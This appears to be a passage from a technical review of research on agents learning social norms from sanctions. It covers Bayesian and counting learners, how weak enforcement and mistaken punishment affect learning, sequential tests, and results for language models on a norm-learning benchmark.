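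The shape of the graph may explain this. The 2016 paper describes it as a random graph, but Cranefield and Dhiman report that it was a tree. A tree has only one route between two nodes unless the traveller doubles back, so nobody could take a detour to comply with a norm. A trip could rule out the norms it would have broken, but it could never support a norm by showing that somebody had avoided an alternative route. At a compliance rate of 99%, punished violations didn't support norms either, so the learner had almost no evidence to distinguish a real norm from a candidate norm that nobody had had occasion to break.

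The row for 100% is the best evidence that the learner can learn from sanctions alone. If it correctly assumed that nobody was respecting the norms, the choice of route was uninformative, so everything it learned came from sanctions. Precision rose from 35% to 57% and recall from 23% to 74%, though results varied widely between runs.

### Do sanctions improve recall?

In Cranefield and colleagues' experiment with a 30% rate of ignoring norms, sanctions raised precision but lowered recall, although recall stayed fairly high. They suggest that mistaken sanctions led the learner to avoid some permitted routes. The drop in recall contradicts their conclusion that sanctions substantially improve it.

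The likelihood ratios make this plausible. If somebody mistakenly punishes a traveller for reaching the fifth node of a route, the sanction supports at least six prohibitions: a general ban on that node, a ban on reaching it directly from the fourth, and a ban on reaching it after each of the four earlier nodes. At a compliance rate of 70%, the sanction favours each prohibition by a factor of 29, so each may well enter the top 18. At 99%, the same mistake has almost no effect, which fits the finding that sanctions mattered more when violations were common.

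The claim about recall may be left over from earlier work. A two-page 2015 summary by Cranefield and colleagues makes the same claim about experiments in which the learner adopted ten norms. The later results instead support the claim that sanctions make the learner more cautious, so it breaks fewer norms but also passes up more permitted routes.

The accounts also differ on how often the learner complied with the norms. The 2015 summary reports compliance at least 70% of the time with many norms and up to 99% with few. Cranefield repeats that range in *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, a talk on the project. The 2016 paper, which describes the experiments in more detail, reports compliance on about 60% of the learner's routes and no clear effect of the number of norms.

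### The comparison with other learners

The 2016 paper compares the Bayesian learner with two others, the counting learner from the park and restaurant studies and the plan-recognition learner. After 20 observations, the Bayesian learner was far ahead:

| Agents ignoring norms | Bayesian: precision / recall | Counting: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
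| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

These averages probably come from 20 runs rather than the 50 that the paper reports. In one row the counting learner inferred an average of 7.35 norms, which is impossible over 50 runs because the total would be 367.5. All the averages of this kind are consistent with 20 runs. The gap in recall is so large that the number of runs hardly matters.

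The counting learner also seems to have been tested without its verification step, which is a more serious problem. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, the agent keeps only the candidate norms that a neighbour confirms. The 2016 paper doesn't mention this step, and its results would be hard to explain if the learner had used it. Honest, well-informed neighbours would have confirmed only real norms, and obeying real norms can't rule out a compliant route. Yet the learner held as many as 17 norms on average, in a world with seven, and ruled out nearly every compliant route.

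Without verification, the park agent would have to treat all its candidates as norms, so it would stop eating as well as littering. Something similar probably happened on the graph. Most travellers pass through the same few junctions, so those junctions often appear shortly before a sanction, and in a tree, banning one junction cuts off everything beyond it.

Cranefield and colleagues say both rival learners failed because they inferred many more norms than the Bayesian learner. That is true of the plan-recognition learner, which held 25 to 30. But the counting learner held fewer norms than the Bayesian learner in every row of the results, so it failed because of which norms it chose.

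The comparison shows that the counting learner's list of candidate norms is a poor guide to behaviour on its own. That is a fair test of a newcomer among strangers who can't or won't answer questions, but it doesn't show how the learner would do if it had somebody to ask.

The plan-recognition learner also had problems. The comparison used an extended version that tolerates violations by counting the evidence for and against each norm and keeping the norms whose ratio of for to against exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.5, so the learner could keep a norm with almost twice as much evidence against it as for it. The published procedure never counts evidence against an obligation, and it keeps any prohibition that nobody has yet broken, even with no evidence for it.

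On a tree, such a learner would treat every visited node as compulsory and every other node as forbidden. After one trip it could only repeat that trip, and after two different trips it would have no permitted route. The results match this pattern. At the 1% rate, its recall was 11% after one observation and zero after five. If the researchers implemented the procedure as published, the test mostly showed how it handles obligations and unvisited nodes, and left the idea of learning from avoided routes largely untested.

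Cranefield and Dhiman later ran their own learner on the same task. It also uses Bayes' rule, but it searches for norms at random within a grammar instead of working through a fixed list. With 1% of agents ignoring the norms, its precision was 68% and its recall 90%, close to the 2016 learner. With 30% ignoring them, it did somewhat worse on both measures.

### Enforcement was nearly perfect

The experiments varied how often agents ignored the norms, but the rate at which others punished them for it was about 98% in every run. The learner knew this rate and the 1% rate of mistaken sanctions.

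A high rate of violations differs from a low rate of enforcement, and it can even help this learner, because each violation is a chance to see a sanction. With 98% enforcement, a single punished violation is strong evidence for a norm, and a single unpunished one nearly rules it out. With 10% enforcement, each observation is much weaker evidence, so the learner needs more of them to distinguish a norm from a run of spiteful yelling.

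The likelihood table can represent such a society without a change to the method, but Cranefield and colleagues did not simulate one. The park's punishers, who sanctioned 25% of littering or 5% of eating, would have been a much harder test.

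## What rate of enforcement does a learner need?

No single rate is enough for every learner in every society. A learner that uses Bayes' rule and knows how unreliable the punishers are can learn from almost any enforcement rate above zero if it sees enough violations. A learner that counts sanctions needs a minimum rate, which can be as low as 2% or as high as 99%, depending on its threshold, how often people break the norm and how often punishers sanction the wrong person.

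None of the experiments described so far tested a range of enforcement rates, so most of the figures below are calculated rather than measured. The calculations use the sanction model of Cranefield and colleagues, which assumes that sanctions are immediate and events are independent.

### Waiting for the first sanction

Suppose mistaken sanctions are so rare that the newcomer can ignore them. The chance that n violations all go unsanctioned is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one sanction, the newcomer needs n to be large enough to bring this down to 5%. It must watch n/v acts on average to see n violations, where v is the violation rate.

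| Enforcement rate | Violations needed | Acts, if 5% are violations | Acts, if 1% are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 25% | 11 | 220 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 29 | 580 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 29,900 |

When the enforcement rate r is low, a learner needs to observe roughly 3/r violations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one sanctioned. A newcomer who watches 60 people litter in a park and sees nobody object can therefore be 95% confident that the enforcement rate is below about 5%, but can't conclude that the park has no norm against littering.

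A learner with a short memory may never learn a norm that is rarely enforced. The park agents remember 20 time steps. If such an agent saw one act of littering per step, its memory would contain no sanction 0.3% of the time at r = 25%, 36% of the time at 5% and 82% of the time at 1%. One of the language-model newcomers that Wynn and colleagues tested kept a record of its last ten debates. The residents always refused to answer messages that broke their rule. If they had refused only 5% of the time, a newcomer that broke the rule ten times in a row would have had a 60% chance of having no refusal in its memory.

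A newcomer also learns less from the first sanction when enforcement is weak. With r and e both at 1%, 299 violations produce about three deserved sanctions and three mistaken ones, so the first sanction the newcomer sees, after a long wait, is as likely as not to be a mistake. The newcomer needs to know how much evidence it has gathered, as well as whether it has seen a sanction.

### How much one violation reveals

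For a Bayesian learner, a punished violation multiplies the odds of the norm by s/e, and an unpunished one multiplies them by 1 − r. The first happens with probability s and the second with probability 1 − s. Because the odds multiply, the sensible way to average these two effects is to average their logarithms:

evidence per violation = s × ln(s/e) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − r)

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Here it measures how quickly data from a society with the norm become distinguishable from data from a society without it. If r is zero, the divergence is zero, because violations then draw sanctions no more often than other actions do. Otherwise it is positive.

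Suppose the learner wants the odds to rise a hundredfold, for example from 1 to 2 against the norm to 50 to 1 in favour. The number of violations this takes is about ln(100), or 4.6, divided by the evidence per violation:

| Enforcement rate | Typical growth in odds per violation (e = 1%) | Violations for a hundredfold gain (e = 1%) | Violations for a hundredfold gain (e = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
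| 98% | × 83 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 25% | × 1.86 | 7.4 | 15.5 |
| 10% | × 1.18 | 28 | 72 |
| 5% | × 1.06 | 80 | 245 |
| 1% | × 1.004 | 1,200 | 5,100 |

Again, dividing by v gives the number of acts. If 5% of acts are littering and e is 1%, the newcomer has to watch about 150 acts at an enforcement rate of 25%, 1,600 at 5% and 24,000 at 1%.

The number of violations a learner needs to observe rises faster than the enforcement rate falls. With the rate of mistaken sanctions, e, at 1%, halving the enforcement rate, r, from 50% to 25% multiplies the number needed by 2.6, and halving it from 1% to 0.5% multiplies it by 3.6. Once r is small compared with e, the learner has to distinguish two nearly equal frequencies, and the number of observations this takes grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. Reducing mistakes can therefore help as much as increasing enforcement. At r = 1%, doubling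 enforcement cuts the number of violations needed from 1,200 to about 360, while reducing mistaken sanctions from 1% to 0.1% cuts it to about 280.

A cleverer learner could not do much better with the same evidence. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower bound for any procedure that takes independent observations one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim. If the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most α, and a true claim is certain to be accepted eventually, the average number of observations needed is at least ln(1/α) divided by the KL divergence. The table uses this formula with α at 1%. The bound applies to counting learners, Bayesian learners and language models, as long as they learn only from what follows violations.

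This depends on each violation's chance of being punished being independent of the others, which may not be true in a real park. If the only punisher always sits by the fountain, a newcomer who watches the pond could see a thousand wrappers dropped without seeing anyone punished, and so learn nothing, whatever the park's average rate of enforcement.

### When the violation itself counts against the norm

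The table considers only sanctions. Cranefield and colleagues' full learner also counts each violation as evidence against the norm. When people can choose between routes, the learner sees some of them take the lawful one, which offsets that evidence. This offset is missing if each destination has only one route, because law-abiding people avoid a violation by not making the trip, and the learner can't observe a trip that wasn't made.

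This gives the Bayesian learner a minimum enforcement rate after all. If 70% of agents respect the norms, each trip along a forbidden route multiplies the odds that the norm is real by 0.3 before the learner considers any sanction. At r = 25% and e = 1%, the odds still fall by almost half with each violation once sanctions are counted. Enforcement has to reach about 40% before violations support the norm on balance. If only 40% of agents respect the norms, about 22% is enough. If 99% do, even perfect enforcement only keeps the odds from falling.

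### When to stop watching

A learner that has to watch a few violations or a few thousand, depending on the society, can't sensibly fix the number in advance. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a procedure for this situation, the sequential probability ratio test. The entry *Sequential probability ratio test* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes it. Applied to a norm, it works like this:

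1. The learner chooses an upper limit, B, and a lower limit, A.
2. After each violation of the candidate norm, it multiplies together all the likelihood ratios so far.
3. If the product is B or more, it accepts the norm. If it is A or less, it decides that there is no norm.
4. If the product is between the two, it keeps watching.

The error rates the learner will tolerate determine the limits. For a 1% chance of accepting a norm that doesn't exist and a 1% chance of rejecting one that does, B is about 99 and A is about 1/99.

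With r at 25% and e at 1%, this rule is simple enough for a park visitor to apply in their head. The visitor can conclude that there is a norm if two of the first eight litterers get yelled at, and that there isn't one if 16 people litter and nobody yells at any of them. Most cases in between require more observations. For example, three yells are enough to conclude that there is a norm if they come within the first 20 acts of littering.

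One yell is never enough here, because it multiplies the odds by only 25.75. Accepting a real norm takes between nine and ten violations on average, more than the theoretical 7.4 in the table, because the evidence arrives in large steps and the last step usually carries the product well past the limit.

Dismissing a norm that doesn't exist takes longer. The entry's formula, which ignores the overshoot, gives these averages for 1% errors and e = 1%:

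| Enforcement rate, if the norm exists | Acts needed to accept a real norm | Acts needed to dismiss a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 18 |
| 5% | 78 | 137 |
| 1% | 1,170 | 1,470 |

The learner dismisses a candidate norm because it sees people get away with acts the norm would forbid, but where enforcement is weak, people also get away with breaking real norms.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same or smaller error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test, whether or not the norm exists. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the sequential test in many cases needs half as many observations or fewer, compared with a test that fixes the number beforehand. The park agents instead search their memory every few steps and start from whatever is in it, so they lose any evidence more than 20 steps old, however suggestive it was.

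#### Many candidates at once

A newcomer usually considers more than one possible norm. Cranefield and Dhiman's learner started with 1,932 candidates. If it accepted every candidate whose odds rose a hundredfold, it could accept as many as 19 by chance in a society with no norms.

A stricter limit fixes this. To keep the chance of even one such error below 1%, the learner can require a gain of 193,200 instead of 100. Evidence accumulates by multiplication, so the learner needs only about 2.6 times as many violations of each norm, or roughly 20 at r = 25% and 210 at 5%.

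A stricter limit doesn't help with candidates that overlap a real norm, such as "no littering" and "no littering near the pond", because both can beat the hypothesis that there is no norm. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes a version of Wald's test for many hypotheses that accepts one only when it has beaten every rival by a set margin. Lorden showed that when the permitted errors are small, this test needs extremely close to the fewest observations possible. But it assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true, and a park can have several norms. To use the test directly, a newcomer would have to treat each combination of norms as a separate hypothesis, and 1,932 candidates have an astronomical number of combinations.

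### Assuming the wrong rate

So far the learner has known the enforcement rate, r. If it instead assumes a rate that is much too high, it can reject a real norm and become more confident in that mistake as it observes more.

For a learner that assumes r = 98% and e = 1%, punished and unpunished violations cancel out when about 46% of violations draw a sanction. Below that share, the odds of a real norm drift towards zero. The lower the assumed rate, the lower this break-even point:

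| Assumed enforcement rate | Learner ends up rejecting a real norm if fewer than this share of violations draw a sanction | Effect of ten violations, one of them punished |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 46% | odds ÷ 20 trillion |
| 25% | 8% | odds × 1.9 |
| 10% | 4% | odds × 4.2 |
| 5% | 3% | odds × 3.7 |

The last column shows how badly the first learner can go wrong. Ten people litter and somebody yells at one of them, as expected in a society that punishes a tenth of its litterers. A learner that assumes 10% enforcement now thinks the norm is about four times as likely as before. A learner that assumes 98% enforcement has almost ruled the norm out, and would need to see seven punished violations in a row to return to its original estimate.

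Assuming too low a rate is much less harmful. In a society that punishes 98% of violations, a learner that assumes 10% needs about two violations instead of one for a hundredfold gain. It also remains unlikely to accept a norm that doesn't exist, because the 1% limit on that error holds for any assumed r, provided the learner is right about e. But it dismisses false candidates more slowly, needing nearly 60 acts instead of one or two.

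A newcomer that doesn't know r should therefore assume a rate near the lowest it cares about or, better, consider several rates at once. If it gives equal weight to 98% and 10%, its odds after any sequence of events are at least half of what they would have been under the better assumption. In the example of one yell in ten, the odds roughly double. In theory, a learner that doesn't know r at all also needs only modestly more observations. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the true rate may be arbitrarily close to the rate for a society without the norm, the number of observations needed is unavoidably multiplied by an extra factor, but this factor grows only as the logarithm of a logarithm.

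A learner that doesn't know e may need to see far more violations. The bound then depends on the no-norm society that most resembles the learner's own. Suppose the true e is 1%, but the learner can't rule out values up to 5%. It then has to show that littering draws sanctions more than 5% of the time. At r = 25%, this raises the minimum from about 7 violations to 19. At r = 5%, littering draws sanctions only 5.95% of the time, and the minimum rises from 80 violations to about 5,100.

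The easier rate to measure is e, because a newcomer sees far more people walking and feeding the ducks than littering, and each walker or duck feeder who isn't rebuked is evidence that mistaken sanctions are rare. The learner in the 2016 paper already knows e, but a learner that doesn't should collect this evidence before it tries to identify a weakly enforced norm.

### A floor for learners that count

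A counting learner doesn't assume any rate, but its identification threshold has a similar effect. Consider a simplified version that looks only at the act just before each sanction, so its window size is one. Out of all observed acts, a share vs are violations that draw a sanction, and a share (1 − v)e are other acts that do. The score of the real norm settles at:

score = vs / (vs + (1 − v)e)

The learner keeps the norm if this reaches its threshold. With e at 1%, the lowest enforcement rates that achieve this are:

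| Share of acts that break the norm | Threshold 25% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 18% | 57% |
| 1% | 32% | 99% | impossible |

When violations are rarer, both learners wait longer. The counting learner also needs a higher enforcement rate, because mistaken sanctions then make up a larger share of all sanctions. At a threshold of 50%, if fewer than about 0.99% of acts are violations, the real norm stays below the threshold even with perfect enforcement.

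*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* is therefore right that learning from violations is difficult, if not impossible, where agents largely comply. Suppose 1% of acts are littering, r is 25% and e is 1%. Learning is difficult for a Bayesian learner that knows the rates, since it needs to watch about 740 acts for a hundredfold gain in odds. It is impossible for a counting learner with a threshold of 50%, because the norm's score settles at 21%. The counting learner may accept the norm by luck when it has seen only one or two sanctions, but the longer its memory, the more reliably it will reject the norm.

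The minimum also depends heavily on e. For a learner with a threshold of 50% in a society where 5% of acts are violations, increasing e from 1% to 5% raises the required enforcement rate from 18% to 95%.

Lowering the threshold involves a tradeoff. At 25%, the learner can pick up a norm that is enforced only 5% of the time. But if half of all acts in the park are steps along a path, about 39% of the sanctions will follow a step, simply because people are often walking when someone yells at them by mistake, and walking will score higher than littering.

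The real park agents use a window of three. If each act is independent of the last, about one in ten mistaken sanctions falls on an act that came just after littering. This raises the score of littering and lowers the minimum at a threshold of 50% from 18% to about 14%. A wider window also raises the scores of harmless acts, so the learner has more candidates to check.

### Littering at 25%, eating at 5%

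The simulation with four parks in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* comes closest to testing different enforcement rates. Two agents punished 25% of littering, and two others punished 5% of eating. All four punishers could move between parks, so the norms in a park changed as they came and went.

The paper follows one observer that entered a park with both kinds of punishers at step 177. The observer identified the norm against littering before the norm against eating, and held both between steps 250 and 268. The paper attributes this order to the higher probability of punishment for littering.

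The observer's earlier history doesn't fit this explanation very well. It had begun the simulation in the same park, which also had both kinds of punisher at the start, and on that first visit it identified the norm against eating. One agent finding the more weakly enforced norm first on one of two visits is little evidence for a general rule.

The gap between the two norms was probably also smaller than the rates suggest, because agents ate more often than they littered. If a quarter of meals led to littering, as in the earlier version of the simulation, 100 meals would produce about six yells at litterers and five at eaters. With numbers so close, either norm could easily come first.

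The norm against eating had another advantage, since the counting algorithm lists "no eating" as a candidate wherever somebody punishes littering. A neighbour's answer then determines whether the candidate becomes a norm. In a park with both kinds of punisher, the observer could have learned the norm against eating from yells about litter and a conversation with somebody who disapproved of eating, without relying on the 5% rate.

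Parks with only one kind of punisher are more informative. At about step 440, an agent that objected to eating moved into a park where nobody was enforcing anything, and agents there began to identify the norm against eating. The first agent to punish littering did not arrive until about step 463. So an enforcement rate of 5% was enough for at least some agents, apparently within a couple of dozen steps.

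The waiting time would lead us to expect this. These punishers made no mistakes, so the counting learner didn't need a minimum rate of enforcement. It only had to see a sanction and find somebody to confirm the norm. Each park had about a dozen agents, all eating as they went, so the first yell might not take long even at 5%.

The simulation shows that agents can learn a norm with 5% enforcement when punishers make no mistakes, violations are frequent and neighbours answer questions honestly. It doesn't show how much worse 5% is than 25%, because the two rates applied to different acts, which also differed in frequency and number of punishers. In one park, more agents knew the norm against littering than the norm against eating, and the paper gives as a reason that more agents punished littering. A better test would include some mistaken sanctions and vary only the enforcement rate, r, while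 keeping the act, its frequency and the number of punishers the same.

### Language models and the theoretical minimum

The calculations give the least evidence that an ideal learner could manage with. Language models seem to need far more.

In one run of the café and shop test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule against moving within six squares of an agent from another social group. It held to this rule from step 40 to step 96, while it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty. It gave up the rule only when it was penalized for a move of its own. Enforcement in this test was perfect, and a learner that assumed so would have dropped the rule after the first unpenalized move. Even a learner that assumed a 5% enforcement rate would have cut the odds that the rule was real by a factor of about 7,000 after all 173 moves.

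More time may not solve the problem either. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then mostly levelled off short of the right answer, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties until step 200. A Bayesian learner can make up for weaker enforcement by learning for longer, but extra time doesn't help a model that stops learning after 50 steps. Such a model may need a much higher enforcement rate than the formulas give.

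How much higher is unknown, because neither Li and colleagues nor Wynn and colleagues tried weaker enforcement.

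## What goes wrong when most violations go unpunished?

A learner that sees too few sanctions may fail to learn a norm, or discard one it had already learned. It may also settle on a narrower rule that covers only the violations it saw punished.

### Losing a norm when punishment stops

In one run of the restaurant simulation, the waiters stopped punishing customers who didn't tip at iteration 300 and started again at iteration 600. Agents that had identified the tipping norm searched for it again after 50 iterations and deleted it if they didn't find it. They began to lose the norm at iteration 400, and by iteration 500 none of them had it. Some had found it again by iteration 700, and all of them had by iteration 850.

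The norm therefore took 200 iterations to disappear and 250 to come back. An agent has to confirm a candidate norm with a neighbour, and when punishment resumed, the waiters may have been the only agents left who could confirm this norm.

Norms also disappeared from the parks in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*. In one park, only one agent punished littering. It left at about step 164, and by step 200 no agent there held the norm against littering. Turnover caused part of the loss, because agents that knew the norm moved away and their replacements arrived with no norms.

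Whether an agent is wrong to delete a norm depends on why the sanctions stopped. If the waiters have permanently stopped sanctioning customers who don't tip, tipping is no longer a norm, because no sanctions enforce it, and the agents are right to drop it. But the agents will have to learn the norm again if the waiters have only paused.

An agent can also lose a norm while enforcement stays the same. Some restaurant agents lengthened their memory when they found no norm and shortened it when they did, to save computation. One of them found the tipping norm at iteration 75 with a memory length of 40. It then cut its memory to 35, lost the norm, and didn't find it again until iteration 250, after it had extended its memory to 50. The waiters punished only some offenders, so the shorter memory probably held too few sanctions. In another test, an agent that could lengthen its memory needed 28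 searches to find the norm, while one with a fixed memory length of 5 needed 99.

Another safeguard is for agents to remember the norms of societies they have left. When the park agents did this, an average of 77% of the agents in a society had identified its norm, compared with 47% when they didn't. An agent that returned to a park could ask a neighbour whether the old norm still held, without waiting for a new sanction. This works only if norms are fairly stable and agents come back.

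### Is everybody obeying, or is nobody punishing?

An agent sees no sanctions in either case, so the agents in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* delete the norm in both. The paper acknowledges that this can be a mistake, but notes that an agent can relearn the norm if it is punished as a result. The mistake does little harm if punishers catch every violation, but if they catch only 5%, the agent will litter about 20 times on average before anyone punishes it.

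To tell the two situations apart, an agent has to count violations as well as sanctions. Suppose it watches 1,000 acts in each of two parks and assumes an enforcement rate of 25%. For a Bayesian learner, each unpunished violation multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.75, and acts that break no norm leave the odds unchanged:

| | Littering | Yells | Odds of a norm against littering |
|---|---|---|---|
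| Everybody obeys | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| Nobody punishes | 50 | 0 | ÷ 1.8 million |

A learner that counts only sanctions records a zero for both parks.

"Unchanged" means that an agent that already held the norm should keep it, while a newcomer has no reason to adopt it. The two can reasonably reach different conclusions from watching the same 1,000 acts.

To count violations of a norm, the agent has to remember the norm. Once it has deleted the norm against littering, it has no reason to track littering more than anything else people do in the park. It would do better to move a doubtful norm back to its list of candidates and keep counting violations.

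Deleting norms could also make compliance unstable. If everybody obeys, the sanctions stop, so agents delete the norm and some start to litter. Punishers then sanction them, and the agents learn the norm again. The restaurant simulation couldn't produce this cycle because its customers followed fixed scripts, whatever norms they had identified.

### Drawing the norm too narrowly

Suppose a park forbids littering everywhere, but its only punisher sits by the fountain and yells at everybody who litters there. If a tenth of all littering happens near the fountain, the enforcement rate is 10%. A newcomer who sees that litterers always get yelled at near the fountain and never elsewhere could reasonably conclude that the norm forbids littering only near the fountain and that enforcement is perfect. This explanation predicts exactly the same observations as the true one, so watching for longer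 won't help the newcomer tell them apart.

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as learning from positive and unlabelled data. Here, violations are the positive cases and sanctions are the labels. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that an unlabelled case can be either a true negative or a positive that nobody labelled. Learning is therefore impossible without an assumption about how cases get their labels or how common positives are.

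Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, note that biologists maintain a database of proteins that help carry signals across cell membranes, but nobody keeps a list of the proteins that don't. Similarly, park visitors may yell at people who litter, but they don't tell people who feed the ducks that this is allowed.

Elkan and Noto assume that nobody labels a negative case by mistake. For an act with given features, such as what somebody did and where, this means that:

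P(punished) = P(violation) × P(punished, if it is a violation)

The newcomer can observe only how often a behavior draws a sanction. If people who litter by the pond get yelled at 10% of the time, littering there may always be a violation that draws a sanction 10% of the time, or it may be a violation only 10% of the time, for example after dark, and always draw a sanction then.

To separate the two factors, Elkan and Noto assume that every positive case has the same chance of getting a label, whatever its features. They call this the "selected completely at random" assumption. For norms, the constant chance is the enforcement rate, r, so:

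P(violation) = P(punished) / r

If the assumption holds, a learner can cope with many missing labels. Elkan and Noto generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative data points and labelled 20% of the positives. Their method estimated the labelling rate at 19.3%, and the resulting classifier closely matched one trained on all the labels wherever both kinds of point were common. A learner that only has to rank acts by how likely they are to be violations doesn't need r, because dividing every estimate by the same number doesn't change their order.

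Punishers are probably more selective than this. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes the assumption as unlikely to hold in many situations. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that labelled cases may be those that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. In a park, somebody who leaves behind the remains of a picnic is more likely to get yelled at than somebody who drops a bit of chewing gum.

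A less extreme version of the fountain example shows what selective punishment does to the calculation. Suppose the punisher spends most of the day by the fountain:

| | Litterers | Punished | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the fountain | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Elsewhere | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Total | 70 | 7 | 10% |

One of Elkan and Noto's estimates of r is the highest punishment rate for any kind of act, which is 40% here. The formula then gives littering elsewhere a 5/40, or 12.5%, chance of being a violation, so the learner would probably conclude that the rest of the park has no norm against littering. The estimate they prefer is the average rate over all the punished acts, which is 25%. With that value, littering near the fountain has a 160% chance of being a violation, which is impossible, so the learner can at least tell that the assumption is wrong.

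When sanctions are missing purely at random, the newcomer can also infer too narrow a rule at first. Suppose the newcomer notes 20 yes-or-no details about each litterer, such as whether they are wearing a hat, and each detail is true of half of them. Two punished litterers will have about ten details in common by chance, which suggests rules such as "no littering in a hat". Ten punished litterers will probably have none in common. At an enforcement rate of 10%, the newcomer would have to see about 20 violations to see two punished, and about 100 to see ten punished. More observations therefore correct the rule about hats, but make the newcomer more confident in the rule about the fountain.

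A learner can do better if it accounts for selective punishment. Bekker and colleagues found that accounting for selective labeling improved their classifiers even when they didn't know how the labels had been chosen. But *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods must either estimate each positive case's chance of being labeled or rely on overly restrictive assumptions.

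A newcomer to a park can often see where the punishers are. If it knows that nobody who objects to litter was near the pond, it can disregard the lack of sanctions there. Knowing who was nearby doesn't help if a punisher's decision depends on something the newcomer can't see, such as a bad mood or a friendship with the litterer.

### What silence means

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents assume an act is approved of when somebody could have punished it and didn't. But a lack of punishment can instead mean disapproval. Many dog trainers often give treats and seldom scold, so a dog that gets neither has probably done something wrong.

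Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model how people train a virtual agent:

1. The trainer judges whether the agent's action was correct, and misjudges it with probability ε.
2. If the action seems correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it.
3. If the action seems incorrect, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it.

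The probability of silence is therefore (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct action and εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after an incorrect one. The meaning of silence depends on which probability is larger. The table illustrates this with an error rate of 5% and silence rates of 10% or 90%. The last column shows how many training sessions in two of the researchers' user studies fitted each strategy.

| Strategy | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action | Silence suggests | Sessions |
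|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10% | 10% | nothing | 93 |
| Reward-focused | 14% | 86% | a mistake | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | 86% | 14% | a correct action | 6 |
| Inactive | 90% | 90% | nothing | 3 |

Only 6 of the 227 trainers' sessions relied mainly on punishment, the only response the park's punishers give. People who enforce norms may behave differently from people who train virtual agents. But if park visitors usually thank people who use the bin, a newcomer should take a lack of thanks as a hint that somebody disapproves.

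This model also covers weakly enforced norms. Punishers who never reward anyone and ignore 75% of littering have a μ⁺ of 100% and a μ⁻ of 75%. If they never misjudge an act, silence is 0.75 times as likely after littering as after a permitted act. The Bayesian learner applies the same factor, 1 − r, to an unpunished violation. At an enforcement rate of 5%, the factor is 0.95, so silence is very weak evidence of approval.

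Loftin and colleagues' algorithms can infer a trainer's strategy during training. In their user studies, these algorithms needed less feedback than those that treat rewards and punishments as a numerical score. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* also reports that interpreting silence accurately can make learning significantly faster.

This would be harder in a park. In the model, one trainer responds to one learner and sees every action. A park has many residents with different habits, and silence may only mean that nobody was looking. A newcomer would have to estimate both how likely each resident was to have seen the act and how likely they were to respond if they had.

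### Norms that lose their importance

In some models, unpunished violations directly weaken a norm. In a version of EMIL-A developed by Giulia Andrighetto, Daniel Villatoro and colleagues, each agent tracks a norm's salience, meaning how important the norm seems in the group. Salience goes up when the agent sees others comply or punish violations, and down when it sees violations go unpunished. An agent is less inclined to obey a norm with low salience, so a few unpunished violations can lead to more.

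A norm's salience can fall while the evidence that the norm exists grows. Suppose a simplified salience score rises by 1 for each punished violation and falls by 1 for each unpunished one. After 100 violations, ten of them punished, the score has dropped by 80. But for a Bayesian learner that expected sanctions 10% of the time if the norm existed and 1% of the time, by mistake, if it didn't, the odds that the norm exists would have risen nearly two million-fold.

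Both results can be right, because a society may have a rule and not take it very seriously. The agent goes wrong only if it treats low salience as a sign that the norm doesn't exist, because it could then fail to expect the next sanction.

### Language models and unpunished moves

NormGym, the café and shop test by Li and colleagues, measures whether language models learn from acts that nobody punishes. It doesn't test weak enforcement, because its sanctions immediately follow every violation. Learning from unpunished acts should be easy under such perfect enforcement, since a single unpunished act proves that the act is allowed.

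NormGym has 50 norms in four families:

- Access norms limit where agents may go. For example, everybody must leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms limit how or when agents move, for example by forbidding moves on every third turn.
- Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms divide up seats, doors and space, for example by giving each social group its own seating area.

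The rules are arbitrary so that models can't fall back on familiar etiquette. The newcomer spends 200 steps in a café with five to nine scripted agents. One agent ignores the norm so that the newcomer can observe violations, and the others obey it. At each step the model chooses a move and states what it thinks the norm is.

The researchers then fix the model's final belief and test it in six new episodes, three in the same café and three in another setting. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route to the goals would break the norm. The model succeeds only if it reaches both goals without a violation. These are the success rates in the café:

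| Norm family | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% |
| Procedure | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% |
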